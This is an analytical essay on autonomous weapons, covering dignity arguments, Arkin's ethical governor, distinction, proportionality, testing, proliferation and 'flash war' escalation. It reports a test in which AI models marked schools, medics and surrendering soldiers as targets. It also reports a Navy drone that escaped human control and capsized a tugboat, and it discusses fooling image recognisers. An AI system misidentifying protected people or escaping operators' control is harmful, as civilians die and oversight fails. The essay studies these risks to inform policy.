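Simpson and Müller's argument is weak in its choice of baseline. They compare the weapon to a dam that protects villagers from floods but might itself collapse. Unlike a natural flood, however, the danger to civilians comes from the same army that offers them the safer weapon. Sparrow (2016) makes a similar point about consent in *Robots and respect*. Civilians may well prefer robots to badly trained nineteen-year-olds with guns, but an army that threatens them with one or the other has not obtained meaningful consent. If the war will happen anyway, the lower risk still benefits civilians. But if the weapon makes a government more willing to go to war, the right comparison may be with peace, an objection that Simpson and Müller leave open.

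### The dignity argument

Suppose two trucks, each carrying four enemy soldiers, are driving along empty roads. A soldier watches the first truck through a drone's camera, confirms that the passengers are combatants and fires a missile. An autonomous drone finds the second truck and fires the same kind of missile. Both strikes are lawful, and all eight men die instantly. Someone is responsible for each strike, since the officer who launched the autonomous drone meant it to kill enemy soldiers. If the second strike is still worse, the reason must be how the decision to kill was made.

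Heyns thought it was worse, because giving a machine the power of life and death may violate the right to dignity as well as the right to life. In 2012 the American philosopher Peter Asaro had argued that human rights create a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged that particular use legitimate. Sparrow's 2016 version draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote that whatever we intentionally do to a person must be "aimed at him as a subject". On this view soldiers may kill their enemies, but they have to relate to them as people, for example by considering whether they are combatants at all. The argument can be put like this:

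1. Killing someone in war wrongs them, even if they are a lawful target, unless whoever decides on it can grasp the value of their life.
2. When an autonomous weapon attacks, the machine decides.
3. A machine cannot grasp the value of a life.
4. Therefore killing someone with an autonomous weapon wrongs them.

Opponents of the dignity argument often complain that dignity is too vague to settle anything. In *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, Chengeta responds by tracing the African idea of *ubuntu*, or humanity, from pre-colonial Zimbabwe and pointing out that an equivalent notion has already influenced human rights law, humanitarian law and international criminal law. Lawyers regularly work with vague concepts. A more specific problem is that many human soldiers kill out of hatred or boredom without thinking about the value of a life. Defenders can reply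 that the first premise requires only the capacity to grasp that value, and that the soldier watching the first truck could have had second thoughts.

The claim that the machine decides is harder to defend. Suppose an artillery shell destroys a third truck at a crossroads twenty kilometres from the gun. The shell cannot understand what it hits, and the gun crew never saw the truck. Sparrow raises the same difficulty himself. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably does not know who will die, and when soldiers lay a mine, it is not even settled who its victim will be. If those soldiers can have the right relationship to the people they kill, it is hard to see why an officer who launches an autonomous weapon cannot.

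Defenders answer that a shell does not choose among possible victims. The gunners chose the crossroads and the moment, so people who could understand what they were doing made every choice. An autonomous drone chooses which truck to hit after the last human decision. Sparrow adds that the more promoters praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it becomes to call the weapon a mere tool. But he concedes that some of the autonomous weapons under development when he was writing would have no agency, and that in those cases it is more plausible to say that the officer does the killing. The drone that matches trucks to a stored profile seems to be one of these weapons.

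Defenders of a ban can accept the comparison with mines and condemn mines too, since no person chooses a mine's victims either. Sparrow did so in 2007, and many states have given up anti-personnel mines under the 1997 Ottawa Treaty. This position is consistent, but the usual complaint against mines is that they kill and maim civilians. A mine that killed only soldiers would probably have attracted much less opposition.

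Sparrow also has a fallback argument that applies even if the weapon is only a tool. What counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead person no pain, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and infers that most people think it expresses similar contempt. He admits that this makes the case much weaker than critics might like, but thinks it is enough to justify a treaty.

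Simpson and Müller expect the hostility to fade as robots become familiar, just as reluctance to use supermarket self-checkouts faded. They may be right about the psychology, but people can get used to things that are wrong, and a society may have good reason to protect a convention before it erodes. Skerker and colleagues have a stronger objection. Weapons that people regard as evil in themselves, such as poison gas, are cruel to their victims, but the four men in the second truck suffered no more than the four in the first.

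Skerker and colleagues nevertheless think the dignity argument has some merit, and offer their own version of it. In their view, people who join an army give up their right not to be attacked, but only in relation to agents who can reason morally and understand the value of human life. A commander cannot pass the resulting permission to kill on to a machine that lacks this understanding. This explains why the second strike might wrong the men in the truck even though the first did not. The account depends on the controversial theory that soldiers on both sides have equal rights to kill each other, and Skerker and colleagues offer it mainly to explain why people find these weapons repellent. It also needs to deal with shells and mines, which have no moral understanding either, and which people who enlist presumably know the enemy has.

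Heyns would ban only autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. For him, such control requires that people make the real decisions and can be held responsible for what goes wrong. Presumably he would not count approving a machine's choices without examining them as meaningful control.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules for a machine to follow. The second is that even a machine that always reached the right answer would not act for moral reasons. To show why this matters, they imagine a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people he hates. He obeys all the rules and attacks only legitimate targets, yet something is wrong with what he does.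 They also think we should be uneasy about sending a sociopath to fight, since moral reasons do not move him at all, and an autonomous weapon resembles him in this respect.

The Gradient objects that Purves and colleagues have an outdated picture of AI. Software that learns from examples does not need anyone to write out the rules, so a machine might learn to imitate good moral judgements that its designers could not codify. This weakens the first objection but not the second, because a machine that perfectly imitated a conscientious soldier would still not be acting from conscience.

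A better reply to the second objection is that it "cuts both ways", in the words of Skerker and colleagues, two of whom had helped to write the original argument. A machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones. The soldier who fired at the first truck may have been thinking about a friend who died that morning, or about something unrelated to the attack. If most soldiers killed out of hatred or revenge, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines.

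One can also question whose reasons matter. People don't object to a shell's lack of motives, because the gunner has motives, and the officer who launched an autonomous drone may also have had excellent ones. To sustain their objection, Purves and colleagues have to say, as Sparrow does, that the drone makes a choice that a person used to make. They accept that their objection is a strong reason against these weapons but can be outweighed, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

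### A machine that kills half as many civilians

Suppose human soldiers would kill twenty civilians in a campaign, and autonomous weapons would kill ten while achieving the same military result. Whether real machines could do this is a separate, factual question. In remarks published by the Global Campus of Human Rights, a speaker gives a similar example, in which people make mistakes perhaps 40 per cent of the time and computers 10 per cent, and asks whether we should give up on accountability for the 10 per cent.

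If an autonomous weapon kills ten civilians where soldiers would have killed twenty, we probably don't have to give up accountability for the ten deaths. The families are entitled to know who launched the weapon, on what evidence, and how reliable everyone believed it to be, and an army can be ready to tell them. If it refuses, that is a reason to change the army's procedures. It would be strange to prefer twenty deaths because it is easier to find someone to blame for them, especially as armies do not always punish soldiers who kill civilians. Armies should therefore still have to account for the deaths, but the responsibility gap is not a reason to ban the weapons.

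The right-reasons argument holds only as one consideration among others. Saving the ten people who would otherwise have died seems more important than the purity of anyone's motives, and the argument's proponents leave room for that conclusion.

The dignity argument holds up best, because it never depended on the number of deaths. Sparrow rejects the comparison with human performance outright, arguing that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. That is true, but a commander is choosing between two weapons rather than excusing a crime, and has a legal duty to choose the means that minimise civilian harm, which here is the machine. Heyns would still insist on soldiers if the machine were fully autonomous, which means accepting ten more civilian deaths so that a person makes each decision to kill.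 That view is consistent, but it is especially hard to defend when the main people whose dignity it protects are the enemy combatants, who will die in either case.

If autonomous weapons and human soldiers killed the same number of civilians, using soldiers would cause no extra civilian deaths, and either dignity or motives could be a reasonable ground for preferring soldiers.

Halving total civilian deaths could also hide an injustice that Simpson and Müller's comparison of policies reveals. Suppose soldiers would kill fifteen civilians in one village and five in another, where many families drive the model of truck that the machines target. The machines might kill one person in the first village and nine in the second. The total falls from twenty to ten, but people in the second village are now almost twice as likely to die, for the benefit of their neighbours. A government deciding whether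 to license the weapon would miss this if it looked only at the total, so it would need separate figures for each group of civilians the weapon might strike.

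## Whether machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks engineers could eventually build a weapon that kills fewer civilians than soldiers do. The US Army paid for part of his research. His critics doubt that such a weapon is possible, and some also doubt that he has compared it with the right people.

### Arkin's argument

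In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin starts from how soldiers behave, citing a survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, and the rate was nearly twice as high among those who were very angry. Seventeen per cent thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep to the law in battle, even after training.

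Machines need not have these weaknesses. A robot feels no anger or desire for revenge. It also has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot first. Arkin adds that machines could combine information from more sensors and avoid the human habit of ignoring evidence that contradicts expectations. He thinks this habit contributed to the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could also report crimes that people commit.

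Arkin infers that machines could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers, though never perfectly. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he suggests that there might then be a moral imperative to use them, like the one Human Rights Watch has seen for using precision-guided bombs in cities. He supports a moratorium on fielding such weapons while research continues, and would accept a ban if the research failed.

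The survey doesn't show how many civilians soldiers kill out of anger, because it counted kicking someone or needlessly damaging property as mistreatment. Arkin's explanations for war crimes also include unclear orders and pressure for a high body count, and he notes that armies sometimes kill civilians deliberately, to punish a population or to help win the war. A robot would carry out a commander's order to do so. Human Rights Watch objected in 2012 that compassion also restrains soldiers, and that a dictator with robots need not fear that his troops will refuse to fire on their own people. Engineers could program robots to refuse unlawful orders, but a dictator would presumably choose robots without that restriction.

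Arkin has also proposed a design he calls an ethical governor. Before the weapon fires, software checks whether the law or the rules of engagement forbid the attack and whether the weapon's orders require it. An algorithm then estimates the harm to civilians and compares it with the military need. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Noel Sharkey (2012), a professor of artificial intelligence at Sheffield, pointed out that the governor has no sensors of its own. It relies on other software, which nobody had built, to detect whether a target is a baby or a wounded soldier.

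Sharkey also objected to the names. The design includes a variable called guilt, V<sub>guilt</sub>, which rises each time a person reports a violation:

IF V<sub>guilt</sub> > Max<sub>guilt</sub>, THEN no lethal action is permitted.

Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and thinks the word "guilt" misleads readers into believing the machine has a conscience. He is right about the word, but a weapon that shuts down after enough reported violations could still be safer than one that doesn't. His objection about sensors is stronger, because a governor that receives a wrong identification will approve the wrong attack.

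### Why armed forces want autonomy

Armed forces have other reasons to want these weapons, the oldest of which is speed. Germany designed its Mantis gun to fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a projectile about three kilometres away, which leaves little time for a person to approve the shot. A newer reason is that jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a claim by a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, that ten drones lost their communications link, then used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers.

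Autonomous weapons also need fewer people to operate them. A remotely piloted drone occupies a pilot for the whole flight, while one operator could launch many autonomous drones. Even Human Rights Watch accepts this advantage, and agrees that the weapons reduce the risk to an army's own soldiers. Arkin adds that robots can keep watch for longer and are immune to chemical and biological weapons. These advantages would hold even if the machines were no more careful than soldiers, so armies may well buy them before anyone has shown that Arkin is right.

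### Distinction: surrender, wounds and a farmer's rifle

An autonomous drone might come across three people near a village: an enemy soldier with his hands up, a fighter lying beside his rifle after an explosion, and a farmer walking along a field with a rifle on his shoulder. Attackers must spare the soldier if he is clearly surrendering and the fighter if his wounds have put him out of action, provided neither does anything hostile. They must also spare the farmer unless he is taking a direct part in the fighting.

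In 2012 Sharkey gave three reasons why a robot could not tell civilians from combatants. Its sensors could detect that something was human but not much more. Programmers had no definition of a civilian to put into code, since the law defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. And robots lacked the common sense to interpret the situation. Machine learning has weakened his point about definitions, but his point about common sense has held up better. Human Rights Watch has also softened its wording slightly. In 2012 it wrote that the weapons "would not have the ability" to tell soldiers from civilians, while Human Rights Watch (2024) wrote that they "would find it difficult", though it still considered them incompatible with the law.

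A recent test suggests that AI models can fail to recognise that even a surrendering soldier is protected, though he ought to be the easiest of the three for software to identify because raised hands are a visible pattern. Vals AI, an independent evaluator in San Francisco, built a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine with about 200 drone-camera views, and also used real drone footage. It tested 14 current AI models, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. Some repeatedly marked ambulances, or medics treating the wounded, as targets. Models also failed to recognise that soldiers who had laid down their weapons and raised their hands were protected.

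Vals also showed the models satellite images of Minab, in Iran, where an American strike in February 2026 had hit a primary school next to a military compound. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69 per cent of the standard trials. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reported that OpenAI's models were among the best but also made mistakes, and quoted Anthropic's view that today's most advanced systems are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

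These are general-purpose models, and a recogniser trained for the job might do better. Vals cautioned that the study does not measure accuracy in combat, for which such models are still too slow. The study does show that a very capable general model can still be bad at recognising protected people. Error rates from real battlefields would be much better evidence, but published ones are hard to find.

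Instead there are accounts of single attacks. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports that people had directed the drone towards the station, and that onboard software then seems to have picked the exact target, probably propane tanks. If so, the software may have recognised the tanks correctly. The civilians were in danger because people had sent the drone towards the station.

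Wounded fighters are harder to recognise. Human Rights Watch imagines a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once. The intruder may have been knocked over by the blast, may be pretending to be hurt, or may be too badly wounded to be a threat. A soldier at the same distance would often be unsure too, but could shout, walk closer or take the person prisoner. Arkin's robot could in theory risk going closer to check, but a small drone with an explosive charge and twenty minutes of battery cannot guard a prisoner or wait for someone who can. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) warned of the risk to wounded, sick and surrendering combatants, including possible breaches of the rule against giving "no quarter", which forbids attackers to decide that there will be no survivors. Arkin himself lists recognising people who are out of the fight as an unsolved problem.

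The farmer's case depends on what he intends to do. Human Rights Watch cites the argument that a system without emotions cannot predict people's emotions or actions. This seems too strong, since software can learn to recognise an expression without feeling anything. But the drone's camera shows only a man with a rifle, while soldiers who have patrolled the area may know that farmers there carry rifles to protect against wolves, or that this man waved at them yesterday.

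Arkin's best answer is that a machine has no life to lose, so a commander could allow it to fire only at people who have already opened fire. The farmer would then be fairly safe, probably safer than with a nervous nineteen-year-old soldier. But the machine would also let through a fighter on his way to an ambush, so the army would be giving up attacks that the law allows. This conflicts with Arkin's hope of improving compliance without reducing military performance. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a person's status can change just before the strike.

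### Proportionality

Recognising a tank is a classification task. People can check the answer, and engineers can train software on thousands of labelled images. Nobody can label attacks as proportionate in the same way, because the law compares expected civilian harm with military advantage, and the two have no common unit.

When a weapon is about to destroy a bridge that a family is driving across, software may be able to estimate the chance that the family will die. But the value of destroying the bridge depends on the commander's plans and on what the enemy is doing elsewhere. The bridge might hardly matter on Monday but become important on Tuesday because an enemy brigade needs it to escape, and the camera image could be identical on both days.

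Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is reducing harm by choosing the right munition and aiming it well. The US military already had software for this, called bugsplat. In his example, the software might reduce the deaths at a school of 200 children to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. An algorithm like the one in Arkin's governor can compare harm with advantage only if somebody has specified how much military gain is worth a civilian's life.

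Human Rights Watch adds that international judges ask what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, and that the ICRC's commentary calls the proportionality test a matter of "common sense and good faith". It concludes that nobody could program a robot to make this judgement. That may be too pessimistic. Language models can now write a fluent assessment of whether an attack is proportionate, which no software could do in 2012. But there is no set of correct answers to check that assessment against. Engineers could train a model on commanders' past decisions, but it would learn their mistakes too.

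A commander can also weigh civilian harm against military advantage in advance, for instance by forbidding the weapon to strike if it detects anyone else within 100 metres of the target. The weapon then only has to detect people, which is a classification task. This works well where civilians are rare. In a town the weapon would almost never fire, unless the commander allowed it to kill a certain number of bystanders. The commander would have to choose that number before knowing which target the weapon would find, or what destroying it would be worth.

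### Who can cancel the attack

The duty to cancel an attack continues after launch. Suppose a column of refugees turns onto a road that a drone is searching for trucks. A remote pilot who sees them can steer away. If the drone is autonomous, an operator can call it back if the link works and someone is watching and has enough time. According to Human Rights Watch, the robotics writer Peter Singer put the time to override C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx, at half a second.

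Arkin (2015) would design every autonomous weapon so that people could override it during an attack. But jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy, and a jammed drone can't receive an order to stop, so the override is likely to fail in the situation the army bought the weapon for.

Arkin suggests that engineers work on software that decides when *not* to fire, so that a weapon such as a cruise missile could cancel its own attack. A missile that turned away when a school bus appeared would be an improvement, since ordinary shells and many missiles hit whatever is there when they arrive. But the missile could react only to what its sensors detect. If a ceasefire begins, or villagers borrow the army's trucks to evacuate a hospital, the sensors would not reveal it, even though headquarters may hear about it within minutes. A commander can reduce this danger by keeping the weapon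 active for only a short time.

### Confining the weapon to simpler places

Most of these difficulties shrink if a military uses the weapon only in certain settings. Arkin proposes narrow missions in high-intensity wars between states, with robots working alongside soldiers rather than replacing them. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea is an even simpler case. A fast missile heading for the ship is a military target by its nature, it has no one on board, and there is usually nobody nearby for the debris to hit. An autonomous gun can therefore satisfy all three legal principles there.

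But civilians can be harmed at sea too. The *Vincennes* was at sea when it shot down the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the campaigner Anna Hehir (2026) mentions a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the tugboat's captain. Going by her account, the drone had not mistaken the tugboat for a target, but limits on where a drone may operate only help if the drone stays within them.

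Confining the weapons also removes much of Arkin's humanitarian argument. His evidence about misconduct comes largely from Iraq and Vietnam, where soldiers were fighting insurgents among civilians, and he would keep autonomous weapons out of such wars. When a ship's gun shoots at a missile, no soldier's fear or desire for revenge endangers civilians, so a machine can improve little. Clearing rooms, one of the missions Arkin suggests, does involve frightened soldiers and people who may be civilians, but the robot would have to tell a gunman from a father holding a torch. So the settings where an autonomous weapon can most easily obey the law are mostly ones where soldiers would kill few civilians anyway, and the case for using it there rests on the military reasons.

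### Legal review and testing

States already have a procedure for deciding whether a weapon can be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. Human Rights Watch also wants them to apply the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that appeals to humanity and public conscience where no treaty covers a case. It wants reviews to begin at the design stage and continue until the state signs a production contract.

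Each government reviews its own weapons. According to a text in the ICRC's casebook, these reviews rely on good faith and states do not have to publish the results. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it has formally reviewed weapons since 1947.

Much depends on what reviewers count as a new weapon. Human Rights Watch describes reports that American military lawyers saw no need to review the Predator drone armed with Hellfire missiles, because the drone and the missile had each passed review separately. A software update could change an autonomous weapon more than a new missile would, yet the weapon would look the same. Sharkey also worried about the timing of reviews, since a robot becomes a weapon only when somebody arms it, and by then the army may have spent most of the money.

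The problem is worse for software that keeps learning after deployment, because the weapon in use may no longer behave like the one lawyers approved. The ICRC thinks such a weapon could be indiscriminate by nature, since its user cannot predict its effects. Most AI systems do not learn this way. Developers can test a fixed system against known scenarios, but good results in one place may not carry over to another.

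Autonomous weapons may misidentify targets when conditions differ from those they were built and tested for. Popular Science's *Autonomous weapons could make grave errors in war* describes a 2020 video demonstration in which a military sensor company claimed its software could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. The article also cites a 2021 study by the UN's disarmament research institute, which warned that battlefield data always vary more than the limited sample engineers use to build and check a system. For example, a camera that works in desert sunlight may misread a headlight in fog.

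A weapon can also become more dangerous even if its error rate does not rise. Suppose its software recognises 95 per cent of military trucks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones as military. The table shows what happens if 2,000 trucks pass on each of two roads.

| | Military trucks | Civilian trucks | Military trucks flagged | Civilian trucks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road at the front | 1,900 | 100 | 1,805 | 5 |
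| Road behind the front | 100 | 1,900 | 95 | 95 |

At the front, about one flagged truck in 360 is civilian, compared with one in two on the other road. An army that tested the weapon only at the front would rate it highly and miss the much higher error rate on the other road.

Enemies could also exploit a machine's weaknesses. In one experiment, researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an image recogniser mistook the apple for an iPod. Soldiers who learned of a similar weakness in an autonomous weapon could disguise their trucks or make the weapon attack something else. In an article for the United Nations Association, Sharkey asked how anyone could fully test a system against adaptive and unpredictable enemies. He added that the result is unpredictable when two sides' machines meet, because neither side knows the other's program.

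To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon attacks surrendering soldiers in fewer than one in a thousand cases, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. Those trials would also have to resemble the way soldiers really surrender, such as at night, in smoke, or while carrying a wounded friend.

### Which people to compare the machine with

Test results still have to be compared with some standard, and the choice of standard can decide the argument. Arkin wants machines to outperform the soldiers who actually fight, including those who are angry and exhausted. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* sets a higher standard, under which the weapon must act as a responsible combatant would. That standard is a reasonable requirement for calling an attack lawful, but a commander choosing how to attack has to compare the weapon with the other means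 available for the same mission.

Often the best alternative to an autonomous weapon is a drone with a remote pilot. The pilot is in no danger either, so can also wait before firing, and can use the same cameras and recognition software. Much of the benefit that Arkin expects from a machine without fear therefore comes from taking people out of the vehicle, and they could still make the decision remotely. He points out that remote operators have also been involved in abuses, so the pilot would not necessarily do better than the machine. If jamming rules out a remote pilot, the alternative may be artillery, an infantry patrol or no attack, and the machine could be much better than some of these and much worse than others.

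Sharkey would rather improve soldiers by finding out where their moral reasoning fails and giving them better training and supervision. A fair comparison between soldiers and machines should allow for that improvement, especially if the machines need decades of research.

Civilian deaths can also result from failures that have nothing to do with a soldier's anger or fear. Investigators of the Minab strike found that an analyst's note had been missed and that military systems did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed*. An autonomous weapon given the same outdated target would also have hit the school.

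## Proliferation, cheap killing and accidental escalation

An autonomous weapon that never broke the law could still make the world more dangerous. It might let a few people kill thousands, make governments more willing to fight, or start a war that nobody chose. These dangers depend on who has the weapons and how rival weapons react to each other, so we can learn little about them by testing one weapon on its own.

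### Mass killing without an army

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that small autonomous weapons will become weapons of mass destruction. Someone who wants to kill ten thousand people with rifles or piloted drones needs many gunmen or pilots, and some of them may refuse or go to the police. If the drones find their own victims, the attacker mainly needs enough drones. *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell helped to make in 2017, shows palm-sized quadcopters that recognise a face, fly at it and set off an explosive charge. In a BBC lecture in 2021, he said that one shipping container could hold a million such weapons. That looks too high, since a forty-foot container has only about 67 cubic centimetres of space per drone, roughly the volume of one and a half golf balls, but his argument would work just as well if the container held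 fifty thousand.

Cost is not much of an obstacle to killing large numbers of people with autonomous drones. Small piloted attack drones like those both armies fly in Ukraine cost a few hundred dollars each. If an autonomous version cost $500 and one in ten killed one person, killing 1,000 people would take 10,000 drones and cost $5 million. If only one in a hundred succeeded, it would cost $50 million, still far less than a nuclear weapons programme.

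Launching the drones is harder than Russell's argument suggests, because even without pilots, people have to charge the batteries, fit the explosives and set the drones out. If one person can prepare twenty drones an hour, fifty people would need ten hours to prepare 10,000. Armed forces can automate some of this work. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a swarm of 103 Perdix micro-drones that the Pentagon demonstrated in 2016. It also describes two fighter jets releasing such a swarm in flight, but a terrorist group would not have the jets.

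Range is a problem for small drones too. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, write that the smallest can carry a few hundred grams at most and have weak batteries, so something has to carry them close to the target. A determined attacker can arrange that, as Ukraine did in June 2025 when it hid drones in lorries, drove them near air bases deep inside Russia and attacked the bombers parked there. But the attack still needed many operators. President Zelensky said that 117 drones took part, each with its own operator.

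Autonomy weakens some defences but not others. Jamming the control link doesn't stop a drone that can operate without one. Nets and fences work equally well against autonomous and remotely controlled drones, and armies are also developing lasers and microwave weapons. Altmann and Sauer thought it unclear whether attackers or defenders would come out ahead, though military planners already hope to overwhelm defences with numbers. For civilians, a closed door may be the best protection against a drone carrying a few grams of explosive. An attack on an unsuspecting crowd outdoors could be terrible, but an attack on a city would probably kill far fewer people in its second hour than in its first ten minutes, because people would have gone indoors.

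Nobody has yet carried out a massacre with autonomous drones. Piloted drones, however, have killed many civilians. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had deliberately hunted civilians with them around Kherson, killing almost 150 people in under a year. This suggests that a human pilot is a weak moral safeguard. It also fits Russell's point about numbers, because each pursuit occupied a pilot throughout.

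Russell is probably right that autonomy would let a state, or a rich and well-organised armed group, kill thousands of people with far fewer accomplices. It is more doubtful that such weapons would be "weapons of mass destruction". A UN commission's 1948 definition covers future weapons only if their destructive effect is comparable to that of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A swarm that killed a few thousand people might match a chemical attack, but it would be far less destructive than a nuclear bomb dropped on a city. The drones could be worse in one respect, because they could pick out men of fighting age, or people who look as if they belong to a particular ethnic group, and spare the attacker's supporters next door. These concerns are a good reason to ban small weapons that target people, but they hardly apply to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

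### How the weapons could spread

A ban would also have to reach the people most likely to misuse the weapons, which Altmann and Sauer think would be difficult. Making a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large state programme, which other countries can detect and block. The parts of an autonomous weapon, however, are sold for civilian uses, and the software that makes it autonomous is easy to copy or steal. Hamas, Hezbollah and Islamic State had all used armed drones by 2017. A terrorist group wouldn't need the reliability and lawfulness that a professional army would want, and could manage with a crude program that attacks anything shaped like a person.

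Governments might also build the weapons because they expect their rivals to. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, except against things that move faster than people can react. But he added that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to delegate. If every government reasons this way, they could all end up with weapons that none would have introduced first.

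Events since then only partly support this argument. In 2017 Altmann and Sauer expected the weapons to arrive very soon. Piloted drones have spread to many armies and armed groups, but even campaigners for a ban say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in only a few cases. The delay suggests that making a drone choose its targets well enough to be useful is harder than buying the parts. It may also mean that armies with plenty of cheap pilots haven't needed autonomous drones.

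A treaty could still help, even if terrorists ignored it. An armed group can modify a few dozen drones in a workshop, but an attack on the scale Russell describes needs tens of thousands of reliable ones. The easiest way to get those is from a factory that makes them for an army. If no army could buy them, there would be fewer to steal or resell.

### Risking machines instead of soldiers

Leaders who send soldiers to fight have to explain the deaths. If they can send machines instead, the argument goes, they will use force in disputes they would otherwise settle or leave alone. Heyns made this argument about remotely piloted drones when he was the UN's investigator of unlawful killings. Altmann and Sauer extend it to autonomous swarms, which would also be cheap and hard to defend against. They concede that no single feature would change leaders' decisions much, but think that the combination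 gives a strong incentive to attack first.

The argument applies to anything that protects an army's own side. Body armour and long-range missiles also make it easier to go to war by putting fewer soldiers at risk, yet few people would ban body armour. The pilots of remotely piloted drones are already safe, so autonomy mostly adds scale, by letting a government that is short of pilots attack in more places at once. The extra temptation to go to war could therefore be quite small for a country that already has a large fleet of piloted drones.

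Losing a machine rather than a crew can also make it easier for a state to hold back from retaliating. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone over the Gulf. President Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off, saying the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He had also said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. But the absence of a crew may have made Iran more willing to fire. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to shoot at a crewed American plane flying nearby.

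Both effects can be real because they occur at different stages of a crisis. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) observed that scholars increasingly agreed that drones make leaders more willing to start a conflict, but had paid far less attention to how drones affect escalation afterwards. If machines cause more clashes but each clash is less likely to grow, the total amount of war could go up or down, and nobody has the figures to tell which.

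A country's view of this also depends on whether it has the machines. Leaders can be patient when both sides lose only drones, but when one side's drones kill the other side's soldiers or civilians, only the attacker avoids human losses. Simpson and Müller left this case open, since a robot's better aim does not benefit civilians who would otherwise have had peace.

### Flash war

Wars can also start without a leader deciding to fight. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. High-speed trading programs played an essential part by reacting to prices, and to each other, faster than people could follow. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, warned that a "flash war" between weapons reacting in the same way would be far worse than a crash, in an article excerpted by CNAS (2018), the Washington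 research institute where he works. He has since repeated the comparison on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, saying that interactions between machines could escalate in ways that people struggle to control.

A less famous example from Altmann and Sauer shows more clearly how this happens. In 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million. One seller's program always set its price at 0.998 times its competitor's, while the competitor's program always set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. The price therefore doubled about every three rounds of repricing. Both programs followed their owners' instructions, and either rule would have been harmless alone.

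Two navies could get into a similar loop if they patrolled the same strait with armed autonomous boats during a crisis. The timings in this table are invented, but Altmann and Sauer suggest that software could make the first error, mistaking sun glint for a rocket flame.

| Time | Side A's boats | Side B's boats | What officers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Sensors mistake sun glint for a missile launch, and the boats scatter | Patrolling normally | Nothing |
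| 1 second | Still scattering | Software classifies the sudden movement as an attack and turns on targeting radars | Nothing |
| 2 seconds | Software treats the radars as confirmation and fires at the nearest boats | Under fire | An alert appears on A's screens |
| 5 seconds | Still firing | The boats fire back, including at the crewed ship directing A's boats | Alerts appear on both sides |
| 20 seconds | A missile hits the ship and kills sailors | Still firing | Officers start asking what happened |

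The sun glint causes the only false sensor reading. B's software then mistakes evasion for an attack, and A's software mistakes B's reaction for proof of a launch. By the fifth second, both sides are under real fire. A sailor watching the screen counts as a human on the loop, but has only a few seconds to work out that the exchange began with a reflection. Neither navy would have found the problem by testing its own boats because, as Sharkey noted, neither side knows the other's program. During the Cold War, people had time to discover that nuclear attack alarms were false, since missiles took ten to thirty minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

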